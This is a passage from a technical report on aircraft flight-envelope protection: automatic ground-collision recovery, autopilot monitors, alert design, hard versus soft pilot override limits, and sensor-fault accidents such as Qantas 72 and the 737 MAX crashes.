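This order means the system cannot prevent some crashes. If a pilot flies towards a hill too slowly for the manoeuvre, the system displays a message that the speed is too low but does not start an automatic recovery. The argument for accepting these gaps is that a pull-up beneath a tanker aircraft could cause the kind of accident the system exists to prevent. Pilots might also switch off a system that interrupted them without good reason, and would then have no protection.

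#### The 1.5-second criterion

To avoid interfering, the system should act only after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The developers measured this using "time available". It is zero if a recovery started now would only just scrape the ground, and it increases with the time left before that point.

In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and load factors. Each pilot started an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run, the pilots rated the timing of the recovery, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre was. Based on these results, the developers counted an automatic recovery as free of nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remained when it began.

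The system therefore has to act within a narrow window, late enough not to annoy the pilot and early enough for the aircraft to miss the ground. An aircraft descending at 900 feet per second falls 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds, so errors in the terrain map or the predicted path can use up much of the margin. The study measured the judgement of pilots who were awake and expected to pull up. Their judgement is a suitable basis for deciding what counts as a nuisance, but engineers have to use the aircraft's performance and the size of the errors to determine how much margin a safe recovery needs.

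Flight tests gave the timing some support. Skoog and Hook report that pilots sometimes thought they had flown a recovery themselves, and learned only from the recorded data that the system had started it slightly before they did.

#### The May 2016 rescue

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while flying at more than 400 knots over Arizona. According to Edwards AFB, the Air Force base whose test squadron had proved the system, he came from an allied country and was training with the Arizona Air National Guard. The aircraft went from a turn into a dive and dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds.

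The instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered the student to recover three times, at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. A cockpit voice also warned the student about his altitude just before he passed 11,000 feet. At about the time of the third order, Auto GCAS took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up. It recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. An unconscious pilot could not have responded to the warnings or the orders, and a monitor that handed control to him would also have failed.

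Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, relayed a report that this rescue was the system's fourth confirmed save. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground while still in control of it, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these.

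The rescues are strong evidence that an automatic switch can save lives in ordinary service, but weaker evidence for the 98% estimate, because a count of rescues leaves out the crashes the system could not prevent. They also come from an aircraft whose backup manoeuvre pulls 5 g, which a light aircraft or an airliner cannot do.

### Handing control to a pilot

The FAA and NASA autopilot monitor that Skoog and Hook described in 2019 reverses these roles, with the autopilot as the untrusted primary controller and the pilot as the backup. The monitor is meant to let small aircraft use cheaper autopilots. A simple two-axis autopilot for a small Cessna cost $20,000 to $25,000 to install, sometimes more than the aircraft was worth. Loss of control causes more than 40% of fatal accidents in small aircraft, and even a basic autopilot could prevent some of them.

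The proposed monitor for the Cessna R182 would disconnect the autopilot through the same circuit as the disconnect button on the pilot's control yoke. Cutting the autopilot's power instead would give more certainty that it cannot interfere, but re-engaging it would take longer. Only the pilot may turn the autopilot back on, and the monitor must prevent this while the aircraft is outside its safe region. A more advanced version would first try to correct the autopilot's commands and disconnect it only if that failed, though Skoog and Hook acknowledge that the benefit might not justify the extra complexity and cost.

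Researchers tested the basic idea on a small unmanned aircraft. They deliberately gave its autopilot unreliable position data, and the monitor handed control to a human pilot whenever the position jumped too far between readings. The switch worked, but it occurred several times per flight, and at times it was unclear who was flying. After experimenting with delayed alerts, the team concluded that the pilot needs a forceful signal at the moment of transfer.

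#### The effect of reaction time

In the University of Tulsa's roll-only model, which has a 90° bank limit, the autopilot's input ends when the autopilot disconnects, and the aircraft's natural damping begins to slow the roll. The effect of a slow reaction then depends on how fast the aircraft is rolling.

The table gives the latest bank angle at which the monitor could disconnect the autopilot. The figures come from the model's equations, with a one-second delay added for comparison. In this model, full control can sustain a roll rate of at most 45 degrees per second.

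| Pilot's response | Rolling at 20°/s | Rolling at 45°/s |
|---|---|---|
| Full opposite roll immediately | 88° | 83° |
| Full opposite roll after 0.5 s | 83° | 75° |
| Full opposite roll after 1 s | 81° | 70° |
| None | 80° | 68° |

At 45° per second, an immediate recovery stops the roll in about a third of a second, which is shorter than the half-second reaction time. With the delay, the aircraft rolls about 14° before the pilot acts and only about 1° more afterwards, so a faster reaction would help far more than a stronger recovery.

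The safe region for a pilot who takes a second to respond is only slightly larger than the region for one who does nothing. In this model, a designer could assume no help from the pilot and lose only a few degrees of permitted bank, because the roll dies away by itself, unlike many other motions. If the turboprop keeps climbing at 3,000 feet per minute after a disconnection, each second of delay takes it another 50 feet higher. Automated cars that return control to a driver also keep moving during the delay.

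In the model, the pilot recovers perfectly. A real pilot who was reading a chart would first have to notice the disconnection and work out what the aircraft was doing, so a manufacturer would need measured reaction times to set a real limit.

### Optimised switching

Miller and colleagues asked how much more of the time the primary controller could fly the aircraft if a computer learned the switching rule. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to choose between the primary and backup controllers at each step. They gave the network one point for every step with the primary controller in charge and a large penalty if the aircraft entered an unsafe region. They proved that, with a large enough penalty, the best rule is also safe whenever a safe rule exists. But training may not find the best rule, so they tested the network after each round and kept the best version that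 had caused no violations.

In the main aircraft scenario, one simulated aircraft followed another past buildings and other obstacles. The learned rule used the primary controller 86–89% of the time, compared with 66% for simulation-based switching. The learned rule made each decision in about 3 to 4 milliseconds instead of 361 to 375, because running a small network takes much less computation than simulating a flight. Its minimum time to collision was also longer, at about 0.65 seconds compared with 0.37.

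The learned rule had no such advantage for a simpler vehicle moving in two dimensions, where it used the primary controller 48–53% of the time, compared with 65–69% for simulation-based switching. The simulation-based rule in these tests also looked ahead along the primary controller's path, which can make it switch too late. The aircraft result therefore does not show how much better the learned rule is than a monitor that simulates the backup manoeuvre, as Auto GCAS does.

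Using the primary controller for more of the time does not always improve flying. In a separate set of 100 randomised aircraft trials, a network rewarded for maximising the primary controller's use kept it active 89% of the time. Another network, rewarded for staying in formation, kept it active only 59.5% of the time, yet the average distance between the aircraft differed by about 1%. Neither network caused a violation, but 100 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

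Some of the possible gain comes from relying on the primary controller in conditions from which the backup could not recover. Miller and colleagues give the example of a machine that only the primary controller can bring back from a risky condition. The optimal rule lets the machine enter that condition repeatedly and scores higher than a cautious rule, which never does. If the primary controller failed there, the machine would have no safe option left. Unlike a conventional Simplex monitor, an optimised rule may need retraining whenever engineers change the primary controller. It also adds a network with about 645,000 adjustable values to the decision logic, which engineers must be able to verify in the standard design.

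## Alerts and the right to override

A monitor can switch the turboprop to its backup controller within a tenth of a second, but the crew need longer to work out what has happened. At first they may see only that the aircraft has stopped climbing. They need an alert that explains the change before one of them tries to counteract it, and they need to know whether they can overrule the monitor.

### What a refusal alert must convey

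In the original example, the turboprop is cruising at 18,000 feet when its controller sends a target of 27,000. A poor message for the refusal would be:

> ALTITUDE ERROR

The crew could take this to mean that the altimeter has failed, that the aircraft has drifted from its assigned altitude, or that someone has mistyped a number. If they assumed the first, they would start to distrust an instrument that was working. A better message would be:

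> AUTO TARGET 27,000 FT REFUSED
> CEILING 25,000 FT
> HOLDING 18,000 FT
> CHECK TARGET ALTITUDE

The first line identifies the refused command and its source, which matters because neither pilot asked for 27,000 feet. The second gives the limit that applied. The third depends on the monitor's design. If the monitor clamps the target instead of rejecting it, the line should read "CLIMBING TO 25,000 FT", and the crew may have to stop the climb quickly if air traffic control has cleared them only to 18,000. The last line should give the crew a useful action. "REDUCE ALTITUDE" would be wrong here, since the aircraft is at a safe altitude. For a soft limit, the message also has to include instructions for overriding it.

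If a controller keeps its faulty target, the monitor will refuse the command at every check, or 600 times a minute if it checks ten times a second. The crew should get one message, which stays until the request or the limit changes.

When a flight-management computer rejects a pilot's entry of 27,000 feet, the refusal needs less emphasis because the pilot is already looking at the screen. A message beside the entry is enough. The computer should leave the rejected number visible so that the pilot, who may have meant 21,000, can see the mistake.

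### Ranking alerts and showing mode changes

Designers can rank alerts by how soon the crew has to act. The turboprop might have three levels:

| Level | When the crew must act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | The monitor has disconnected the controller, and a pilot must fly the aircraft |
| Caution | Soon | The autopilot has reduced the climb rate to protect the aircraft's speed |
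| Advisory | When convenient | The monitor has refused 27,000 feet, and the aircraft is steady at 18,000 |

The size of the error is a poor guide to the alert level. A target of 60,000 feet is further out of range than one of 25,500, but the aircraft is equally safe after either refusal. The same refusal may need a higher alert level if the aircraft is heading towards a ridge when the monitor refuses a climb, because the crew then have to turn at once.

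The caution in the table is easy to miss because nothing appears to have failed. Suppose the crew select a climb of 2,000 feet per minute at 160 knots, but the engines can sustain only 1,200. If the autopilot held the climb at 2,000, the aircraft would lose speed, at first by about one knot per second. With the engines' surplus power unchanged, it would slow to 120 knots in under 40 seconds and could eventually stall.

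An autopilot with speed protection would give up the selected climb rate to hold a safe speed. That is the right response, but the selector still shows 2,000 feet per minute. A crew expecting to gain 6,000 feet in three minutes will need five, and may not clear high ground or reach an assigned altitude in time. The display should therefore show the selected rate, the actual rate and the reason for the difference. It should also show whether the autopilot will return to the selected rate when enough power is available.

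### Why most alerts may be false

Even a very accurate monitor can produce mostly false alerts if real danger is rare. Suppose the turboprop's controller sends one truly unsafe command per 10,000 flight hours, and the monitor wrongly refuses a safe command once per 100 hours. If the monitor catches every unsafe command, and $r_g$ and $r_f$ are the hourly rates of genuine and false alerts, the genuine share is:

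$\dfrac{r_g}{r_g + r_f} = \dfrac{1/10{,}000}{1/10{,}000 + 1/100} = \dfrac{1}{101}$

About one alert in 100 is genuine. Yet at ten checks a second, this monitor performs 3.6 million checks for each false refusal.

A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would see eight false alerts a year and, on average, one genuine alert every twelve and a half years. If the unsafe commands occur at random, about one pilot in five would finish a 20-year career having seen about 160 false alerts and no genuine ones. Even at ten seconds each, the false alerts would take up only 17 minutes in 10,000 hours. The greater problem is that a pilot who has dismissed dozens of them may dismiss the genuine one as well.

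To make half the alerts genuine, engineers would have to cut false refusals by a factor of 100. They can get part of the way by having the monitor refuse every suspect command immediately but alert the crew only if the refusals continue for two seconds. If nine in ten false refusals end sooner than that and the genuine ones do not, one alert in 11 is genuine. This works when the aircraft is stable after a refusal, but the delay makes it a bad way to tell a pilot to take over. The F-16's 1.5-second criterion for ground collision avoidance also reduces nuisance activations, but it does so by delaying the intervention itself.

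The proportion of genuine alerts also depends on the controller. If the controller sent an unsafe command every 100 hours instead of every 10,000, half the alerts would be genuine, even though the monitor was no better. An airline that replaced this controller with a better one would therefore make each alert its crews received less likely to be genuine. Engineers comparing monitors should look at false refusals per hour as well as the proportion of genuine alerts.

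### Alarm floods and misleading silence

One fault can cause many alerts at once, which is called an alarm flood. Suppose the turboprop's altitude measurement sticks at 26,000 feet. The monitors for mission planning, flight management and guidance might each report a problem, and so might other equipment that uses the measurement. If the crew need ten seconds to handle each message and 12 arrive each minute, the crew fall six messages further behind every minute.

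Designers can group the messages under their likely common cause, here the altitude measurement, and put the most urgent action first. But software that treated every new message as a consequence of the first fault would hide an unrelated problem, such as an overheating engine. The crew should therefore be able to open the full list, and alerts that do not depend on the altitude measurement should remain separate.

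An alert can also mislead people by stopping. The turboprop's low-speed warning might ignore readings below 50 knots, because the airspeed sensor is unreliable there. If the aircraft slowed from 80 knots to 45 with its nose high, the warning would sound and then go silent, even though the danger had increased. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed would rise past 50 knots and the warning would start again, so lowering the nose would seem to the pilot to have caused the problem.

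The designer can avoid this by keeping the warning on until a valid measurement shows that the aircraft has recovered. A separate message should report that the airspeed reading is unreliable, so that pilots don't mistake missing data for safe data.

### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus and Boeing, the two largest makers of airliners, have traditionally given pilots different amounts of authority. According to an opinion article in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, Airbus's flight-envelope protections can reject commands that exceed safety limits (hard limits, in this report's terms), while Boeing typically prefers systems that resist risky inputs but leave the pilot more power (soft limits).

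A pull-up from a dive illustrates the disagreement. The turboprop is descending at 300 knots along a path 30° below the horizontal, and its structure is approved for 2.5 g. At constant speed, it would lose about 680 feet before leveling off in a steady 2.5 g pull-up, but only about 420 feet at 3.5 g. If the ground is 500 feet below, a hard limit of 2.5 g would make a crash certain, while a soft limit would let the pilot exceed 2.5 g and risk bending the wings to avoid the crash.

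But most pull-ups begin with more than 500 feet to spare. In these, a frightened pilot with a soft limit could pull harder than necessary and break the aircraft. With a hard limit, the pilot can immediately pull the control all the way back and let the system deliver 2.5 g, without having to judge the load factor.

The choice between a hard and a soft limit depends on whether the monitor or the pilot is more likely to be wrong, and on the consequences. Suppose one false refusal in 10,000 blocks a manoeuvre the aircraft needs to survive. With the false-alert figures above, a hard limit would then cause one accident per million flight hours. A soft limit would cause the same number if pilots wrongly overrode one genuine refusal in 100 and crashed each time. Reducing false refusals makes a hard limit safer, and also a soft one, because pilots who trust the monitor have less reason to override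 it.

The main argument for an override is that sensors can be wrong. If the airspeed sensor reads far too high, a hard overspeed limit could raise the nose of an aircraft that is already flying slowly, and the pilot could not stop it. The two fatal 737 MAX crashes made the danger of automation acting on faulty sensor data widely known.

Accidents can also happen within hard limits. In 2015 a Germanwings first officer locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew an Airbus A320 into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The A320's full flight-envelope protection limits speed, attitude and load factor, but it does not prevent an ordinary descent towards high ground. Supporters of stronger automation can cite the crash as a reason to add terrain to the limits, and opponents as evidence that a hard limit protects only against the dangers its designers included.

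Designers can combine soft and hard limits in the same aircraft. In the turboprop, a soft torque limit makes sense because a pilot about to hit a hill would accept engine damage to get more power. Pilots have less reason to exceed the altitude ceiling, because an aircraft at 25,000 feet can normally escape danger by turning or descending.

### Off switches and pilots' trust

Light aircraft mostly use soft limits. Plane & Pilot, a magazine for private pilots, uses the term "envelope protection" broadly, though it notes that some people reserve it for systems that a pilot cannot override. Its main example is Garmin's Electronic Stability and Protection, which works even when the autopilot is off. As the aircraft leaves the protected range, the pilot feels gentle resistance in the controls, then a nudge, and then a strong push back towards the range.

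Pilots can turn off the Garmin system in its settings or suspend it by holding down a button on the control yoke. The button is better suited to a brief need, such as a steep turn to avoid another aircraft, because protection returns when the pilot releases it. A pilot who turns protection off in the settings may forget to turn it on again.

Two competing products keep some warnings on after the pilot turns off the active protection. With the S-TEC 3100, the pilot can turn off the protection by switching off the flight director, which displays steering guidance, but still hears warnings about risky trends. Avidyne's DFC90 continues to give both spoken and visual warnings. This is a sensible compromise, because a pilot who wants full control may still want to know that the aircraft is about to stall. All three systems also have a button meant to return the aircraft quickly to straight and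 level flight.

Mooney's Positive Control, an early automatic control system from the 1960s, kept the wings level unless the pilot pressed a button on the yoke, so every ordinary turn required an override. According to Plane & Pilot, some pilots loved it, others hated it and few were neutral. Some owners of early Mooneys still keep the system, and others remove or disconnect it.

Plane & Pilot considers modern light-aircraft protection very safe because it helps prevent loss of control and is easy to turn off. It gives no accident rates, so this is an informed opinion rather than a measured result. A proper comparison would include how often pilots fly with the protection off.

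That fraction can matter more than performance in tests. Suppose one system prevents 98% of loss-of-control accidents when it is on, but interrupts pilots so often that they turn it off for 30% of their flying time. Another prevents 90% and is off for 5% of the time. If accidents are spread evenly over flying time, the first prevents about 69% of them and the second about 86%. The first may do even worse in practice, because pilots are likely to turn it off for manoeuvres close to its limits, where they most need protection.

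### Recording refusals and overrides

An airline can find out whether its crews' distrust is justified only if it records each refusal, because the F-16 flight tests showed that pilots' memories are not enough. The record should contain the requested command, the limit, the measurements the monitor used and the command it sent instead. It should also include what the crew saw or heard, and when anyone overrode the limit or turned off the protection.

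The record should also include refusals too brief to trigger an alert. Otherwise, a controller could send a growing number of unsafe commands for months before anyone noticed.

One aircraft will not produce enough genuine refusals. At the rates used above, a turboprop flying 2,000 hours a year would have 20 false refusals a year but only one genuine refusal every five years. Fifty such aircraft would have about ten genuine refusals and 1,000 false ones each year. To tell them apart, engineers need measurements that the monitor did not use, such as altitude from satellite navigation, because a faulty altimeter could make a false refusal look genuine in the record.

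The airline also has to decide how to use the information. If managers treat every override as misconduct, pilots may hesitate to override when they should, but if nobody reviews overrides, crews may get into the habit of overriding correct limits.

### The debate after the flydubai attack

All these arrangements assume that a pilot with an off switch wants to land the aircraft safely. On 30 September 2026, a flydubai co-pilot allegedly attacked his captain with the cockpit's emergency axe during a flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv. Gulf News' *flydubai incident* reports that UAE prosecutors accuse him of planning to crash the aircraft into the passenger terminal at Ben Gurion Airport. The allegations are still going through the legal process.

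In the flydubai attack, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 carrying more than 170 people fell 16,000 feet in 30 seconds. Passengers and crew overpowered the co-pilot, and two pilots due to fly the return flight landed the aircraft in Saudi Arabia. Payne and Plucinska (2026) report in *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack* that airline executives defended the industry's safety standards but acknowledged that guarding against a rogue pilot was hard.

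#### What limits could have done

According to NDTV's *How Boeing Design Helped flydubai Plane Despite Losing 32,000 Feet Per Minute*, preliminary tracking data showed a top speed of about 690 miles per hour. The normal maximum for the model is about 630, depending on altitude and weather. In Thanh Niên's *Cảm giác ra sao trong máy bay phản lực rơi 4.000 mét*, a flight instructor who recreated the dive in a simulator says the autopilot had disconnected before the dive began. This is a reconstruction, not an investigator's finding. If it is right, limits that applied only to the autopilot's commands would have had no effect.

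Hard limits on the pilots' own commands could have slowed the descent. For example, an aircraft held to 630 miles per hour and a path no steeper than 15° would descend at about 14,000 feet per minute. It would reach the ground from 30,000 feet in just over two minutes, compared with just under one minute at 32,000 feet per minute. The extra minute could be decisive for people trying to enter the cockpit, but the limits alone would not save the aircraft.

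Adding terrain to the limits would protect against more attacks, but every airliner has to approach the ground to land. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, an aircraft covers a kilometre in 14 seconds, so a monitor might have only seconds to tell a landing from an attack on a terminal beside the runway. The F-16's ground collision system avoids this difficulty only by staying inactive during landings.

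The rescue depended on controls that anyone in the cockpit could use, and a system that locked them would have stopped the rescuer as well as the attacker. NDTV reports a passenger's claim that he pulled back on the controls to stop the dive after dragging the attacker off the captain. It adds that the central yokes of a 737 may have been easier for an amateur to use than the side-mounted sticks of an A320.

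#### Who could overrule the pilot

In 2006 Boeing patented an "uninterruptible" autopilot that, as Mint describes it, would detect a security breach, cut off the pilots' controls and let a qualified pilot on the ground fly the aircraft over an encrypted satellite link. Boeing never installed it on its commercial aircraft. Critics of such systems point out that an attacker could hack the link, or a software failure could trigger a takeover when nothing was wrong.

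The second risk is hard to avoid because real attacks are rare. Suppose airlines make 30 million flights a year and a pilot tries to crash one of them. A detector that wrongly reported an attack on one flight in a million would cause 30 false takeovers for each real one. Each false takeover would leave a healthy crew unable to fly their aircraft.

The Indian Express' *Smit Machchhar’s heroism forces a rethink of cockpit safety*, an opinion column named after the flydubai captain, argues that no regulator has been willing to decide who would hold the key to a ground override. It says the two acceptable arrangements are an aircraft that nobody on board or on the ground can turn into a weapon, or a cockpit with a second person to check the first. The flydubai co-pilot was that second person, but the captain's resistance still gave others a chance to intervene.

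Existing emergency systems do not resolve whether automation should be able to override a hostile pilot. Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which is in more than 2,000 aircraft according to Mint, can choose an airport, contact air traffic control and land a light aircraft by itself. But it is meant for emergencies in which the pilot cannot fly, not for those in which the pilot is conscious and hostile.

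Boeing may be moving towards a middle position. Arvinte (2026), in *Cel mai mare pericol la zborul cu avionul*, retells a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The sources expect Boeing's next new aircraft to leave the final decision to its pilots but include automatic safeguards that make a crash harder to cause, whether by accident or on purpose. Boeing declined to discuss deliberate crashes.

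The same report counts at least 800 deaths since 2005 in crashes that US officials suspected or confirmed were deliberate. The Germanwings crash is officially accepted as deliberate, but some others are disputed. Malaysian investigators could not determine why Flight 370 left its course in 2014, and an Indian pilots' group rejects the theory that pilots caused the 2025 Air India crash. The total is a reason to take the threat seriously, but it is too uncertain to show how many lives an automatic safeguard would save.

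A safeguard such as a locked cockpit door can help the wrong person. Airlines reinforced their cockpit doors after the hijackings of September 2001, and the Germanwings first officer later used the lock to keep his captain out. Accounts differ on how rescuers got through the flydubai door. NDTV cites Israel's prime minister, who said that the injured captain unlocked it from inside, while Gulf News reports that an off-duty pilot used an access code. Investigators will need to establish which account is correct, because an access code is a kind of override.

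An off switch could also require both pilots, or take effect only after a delay. Either would hinder a lone attacker. But a captain whose colleague had collapsed could not use a two-pilot switch, and a delay could be fatal if the protection itself were at fault. If a faulty system pushed the turboprop into a descent of 3,000 feet per minute, the aircraft would lose 3,000 feet during a one-minute delay before the crew could begin to recover.

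## When the protection acts on false data

An envelope monitor that can move the controls can turn a wrong measurement into a dangerous command. Suppose the turboprop's monitor prevents stalls by lowering the nose whenever the angle of attack exceeds 15°. In level cruise the true angle is 4°, but a failed sensor reads 20°. Lowering the nose would soon correct an angle that was really too high, but the failed sensor's reading stays at 20°, so the monitor keeps pushing the nose down. If this reduces lift by a fifth of the aircraft's weight, after ten seconds the aircraft has lost about 320 feet and is descending at nearly 3,900 feet per minute.

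A monitor that could only refuse commands would do less harm with the same reading. It might block a climb, but it would leave the aircraft level. A sensor stuck at 4° causes the opposite failure, because the monitor does nothing as a real stall develops. This is less serious than a false high reading, which can leave the crew much worse off than if they had no monitor at all.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false values. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the unit probably labelled the value of one measurement as another. The false air data, which the unit marked as valid, included brief spikes in angle of attack to 50.6°, when the true value was about 2.3°.

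The flight control computers compared the three units' readings 25 times a second. If one unit's reading differed too much from the median (the middle value) for more than a second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. A separate rule covered shorter disturbances. The computers normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2. If either sensor differed too much from the median, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then took one new average without comparing the sensors again or limiting how far the value could jump.

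After the accident, Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation with two spikes from sensor 1:

| Time since the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° (second spike) | 2.3° | 26° |
| 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

Averaging also made the false value look more plausible. The computers would have withdrawn the stall protection if their input had exceeded 30°, but the average of 50.6° and 2.3° was below that limit.

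The stall protection responded by moving the elevators 4°, and a second automatic function, which counteracts a nose-up tendency at high speed, added 6°. For about 1.8 seconds the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on pitch. The aircraft lost 650 feet, throwing almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. The dive injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, and 12 people were seriously hurt. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes after the first.

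The crew received many alerts, but few were useful. The autopilot had disconnected about two minutes before the first dive, and the ATSB found that most of the warnings and cautions that followed were spurious. The faulty unit reported a problem with its inertial data, which include pitch attitude, but the crew received no message that its air data were wrong.

Airbus introduced the design flaw while fixing an earlier problem. It had first used the A320's method of processing angle of attack. During a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991, the two sensors on the right side were briefly wrong, and the computers rejected the correct one on the left. Airbus then redesigned the method and introduced the 1.2-second hold. In its safety assessment, Airbus considered a dive that the crew could not counteract, but identified only one cause, two units sending false data at once.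 It estimated the probability of that at less than one in a billion per flight hour.

The A330 and A340 had one such dive in 28 million flight hours. That is about 36 times Airbus's target rate of one in a billion flight hours, although a single event gives only a rough estimate. The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous rather than catastrophic and found the rate acceptable under the certification rules for that class.

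The ATSB records that Airbus first gave crews a procedure for the fault, then redesigned the calculation so that false data from any one unit could not affect it. The unit's manufacturer also agreed to improve its self-tests. Investigators never found what triggered the fault. They judged a software bug and electromagnetic interference unlikely, and had too little evidence to confirm or rule out a high-energy particle striking a chip.

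### The 737 MAX accidents

The A330 processed readings from three sensors incorrectly. Boeing's 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic function, used only one of them on each flight. Boeing had added MCAS so that the aircraft's handling at high angles of attack would meet certification rules. MCAS responded to a high reading by pushing the nose down, much as a hard envelope limit would, although it was not one.

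MCAS operated when the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand. If the reading was too high, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5° over about ten seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on their control yokes. Five seconds after they released the switches, it could start again if the reading was still too high.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21° higher than the right. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the left sensor's reading jumped to about 75° shortly after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people.

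Both crews had conflicting speed readings and a stall warning that shook the control column. No alert identified MCAS as the cause of the nose-down trim. On the Lion Air aircraft, the message that the two sensors disagreed also did not work, because Boeing's software had linked it to an optional display.

Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and keeps MCAS inactive if their readings differ by more than 5.5° with the flaps up. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. The FAA approved the changes in November 2020.

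### JetBlue 1230

The official record of the third case has more detail on what the aircraft did than on why. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a crew command. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) released a preliminary report in January 2026, and NTSB Reports, an independent website, reproduces its text.

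BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators based on US information, adds that the dive lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The dive probably happened while one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) was taking over from another. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's fault report, which lists a pitch fault in ELAC 2 and identifies that computer as the cause. JetBlue replaced the computer.

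#### Airbus's explanation and the official findings

Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that its analysis of the event found that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Its alert to airlines, quoted by AeroInside, describes a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of ELAC running software version L104. Radiation can corrupt data by changing a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse.

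The NTSB's preliminary text does not mention radiation. It says an Airbus assessment found a concern with the ELAC's software design, which it calls a possible contributing factor. The investigation is ongoing. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, also treats an ELAC malfunction only as a possible contributing factor. Researchers quoted in the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) called the event "uncannily similar" to Qantas 72, but said more information was needed. The comparison does little to support the radiation explanation, because the ATSB could not establish that radiation was involved in the earlier accident.

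None of these official accounts attributes the dive to envelope protection. AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) explains that the ELACs both apply the protections and move the elevators and ailerons, so a fault could affect either task. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) listed L104 as an improvement to the availability of flight-envelope protection, which explains the software's purpose but is not evidence that the protection activated on this flight.

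#### The fleet action

EASA and the FAA ordered airlines to remove L104 from the affected aircraft before their next flight, except for short flights without passengers to a place where the work could be done. Most of the replacements used the earlier version, L103+. EASA acted because an uncommanded elevator movement could, in the worst case, overload the aircraft's structure. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, reported that about 6,000 jets might need the change. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 US aircraft it covers might need work, taking three hours and costing $255 each, excluding parts. According to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*, Airbus later reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the change.

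*Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, includes a possible explanation for how older software could protect a computer against radiation. One contributor suggests that a new condition in a program could make it more sensitive to a changed bit. This suggestion is not a finding about L104.

### Voting among sensors

Three sensors on the turboprop read 4°, 5° and 50°. Their average is about 20°, which would trigger the 15° limit. The median is 5°, so a monitor that uses the median does nothing. The monitor can also reject the 50° reading because it is far from the other two, and continue with the average of 4° and 5°. It then has only two sensors. If they later disagree, it can detect the fault but not identify the faulty sensor.

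Suppose two sensors share a fault and the readings are 4°, 50° and 50°. The median is 50°, so the monitor rejects the correct reading of 4° and lowers the nose. The two faulty sensors appear healthy because they agree. Ice could cause this, and so could calibrating both sensors with the same faulty tool. Airbus knew that two matching false readings could outvote a correct one on the A330, but judged two simultaneous failures extremely improbable.

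That judgement depends on the failures being independent. Suppose each of the turboprop's sensors develops a serious fault once per 100,000 hours. The probability that two fail independently in the same hour is:

$3 \times (10^{-5})^2 = 3 \times 10^{-10}$

If one fault in 100 also affects a second sensor, the probability is:

$3 \times 10^{-5} \times 0.01 = 3 \times 10^{-7}$

Shared faults are then 1,000 times as likely as independent ones. A fourth sensor of the same kind would help little if the same ice could block it. Designers can gain more by adding a measurement that works differently, such as angle of attack estimated from the aircraft's motion.

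### Plausibility checks

A monitor can also test whether a reading is physically believable. In steady, wings-level flight through still air, the angle of attack $\alpha$ is roughly the pitch angle $\theta$ minus the angle of the flight path $\gamma$:

$\alpha \approx \theta - \gamma$

If the turboprop is flying level with its nose 4° up, its angle of attack should be about 4°. A reading of 50° is clearly false, even if two sensors agree on it. This check is less reliable in gusts and hard manoeuvres, when an accurate angle-of-attack reading matters most. It also needs pitch and flight-path measurements from a separate source. On Qantas 72, the unit that sent the false angles also sent false pitch data, although it marked the pitch data as invalid.

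Limits on range and rate of change miss errors that look normal. A sensor that drifts by 0.1° per second never makes a suspicious jump, but after two minutes it is wrong by 12°. If the true angle is 4°, the sensor would then read 16°, which a real aircraft could well reach, and this reading would trigger the turboprop's protection.

Another check is to act only if the reading persists. Below 500 feet, the A330's stall protection acted only after the angle of attack had been high for two seconds. Since the computers rejected any sensor that was wrong for more than one second, spikes like those on Qantas 72 could not trigger the protection near the ground. The delay also applies to a real stall, so an angle of attack rising by 5° per second would increase by another 10° before the protection responded.

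### Paired computers and limited authority

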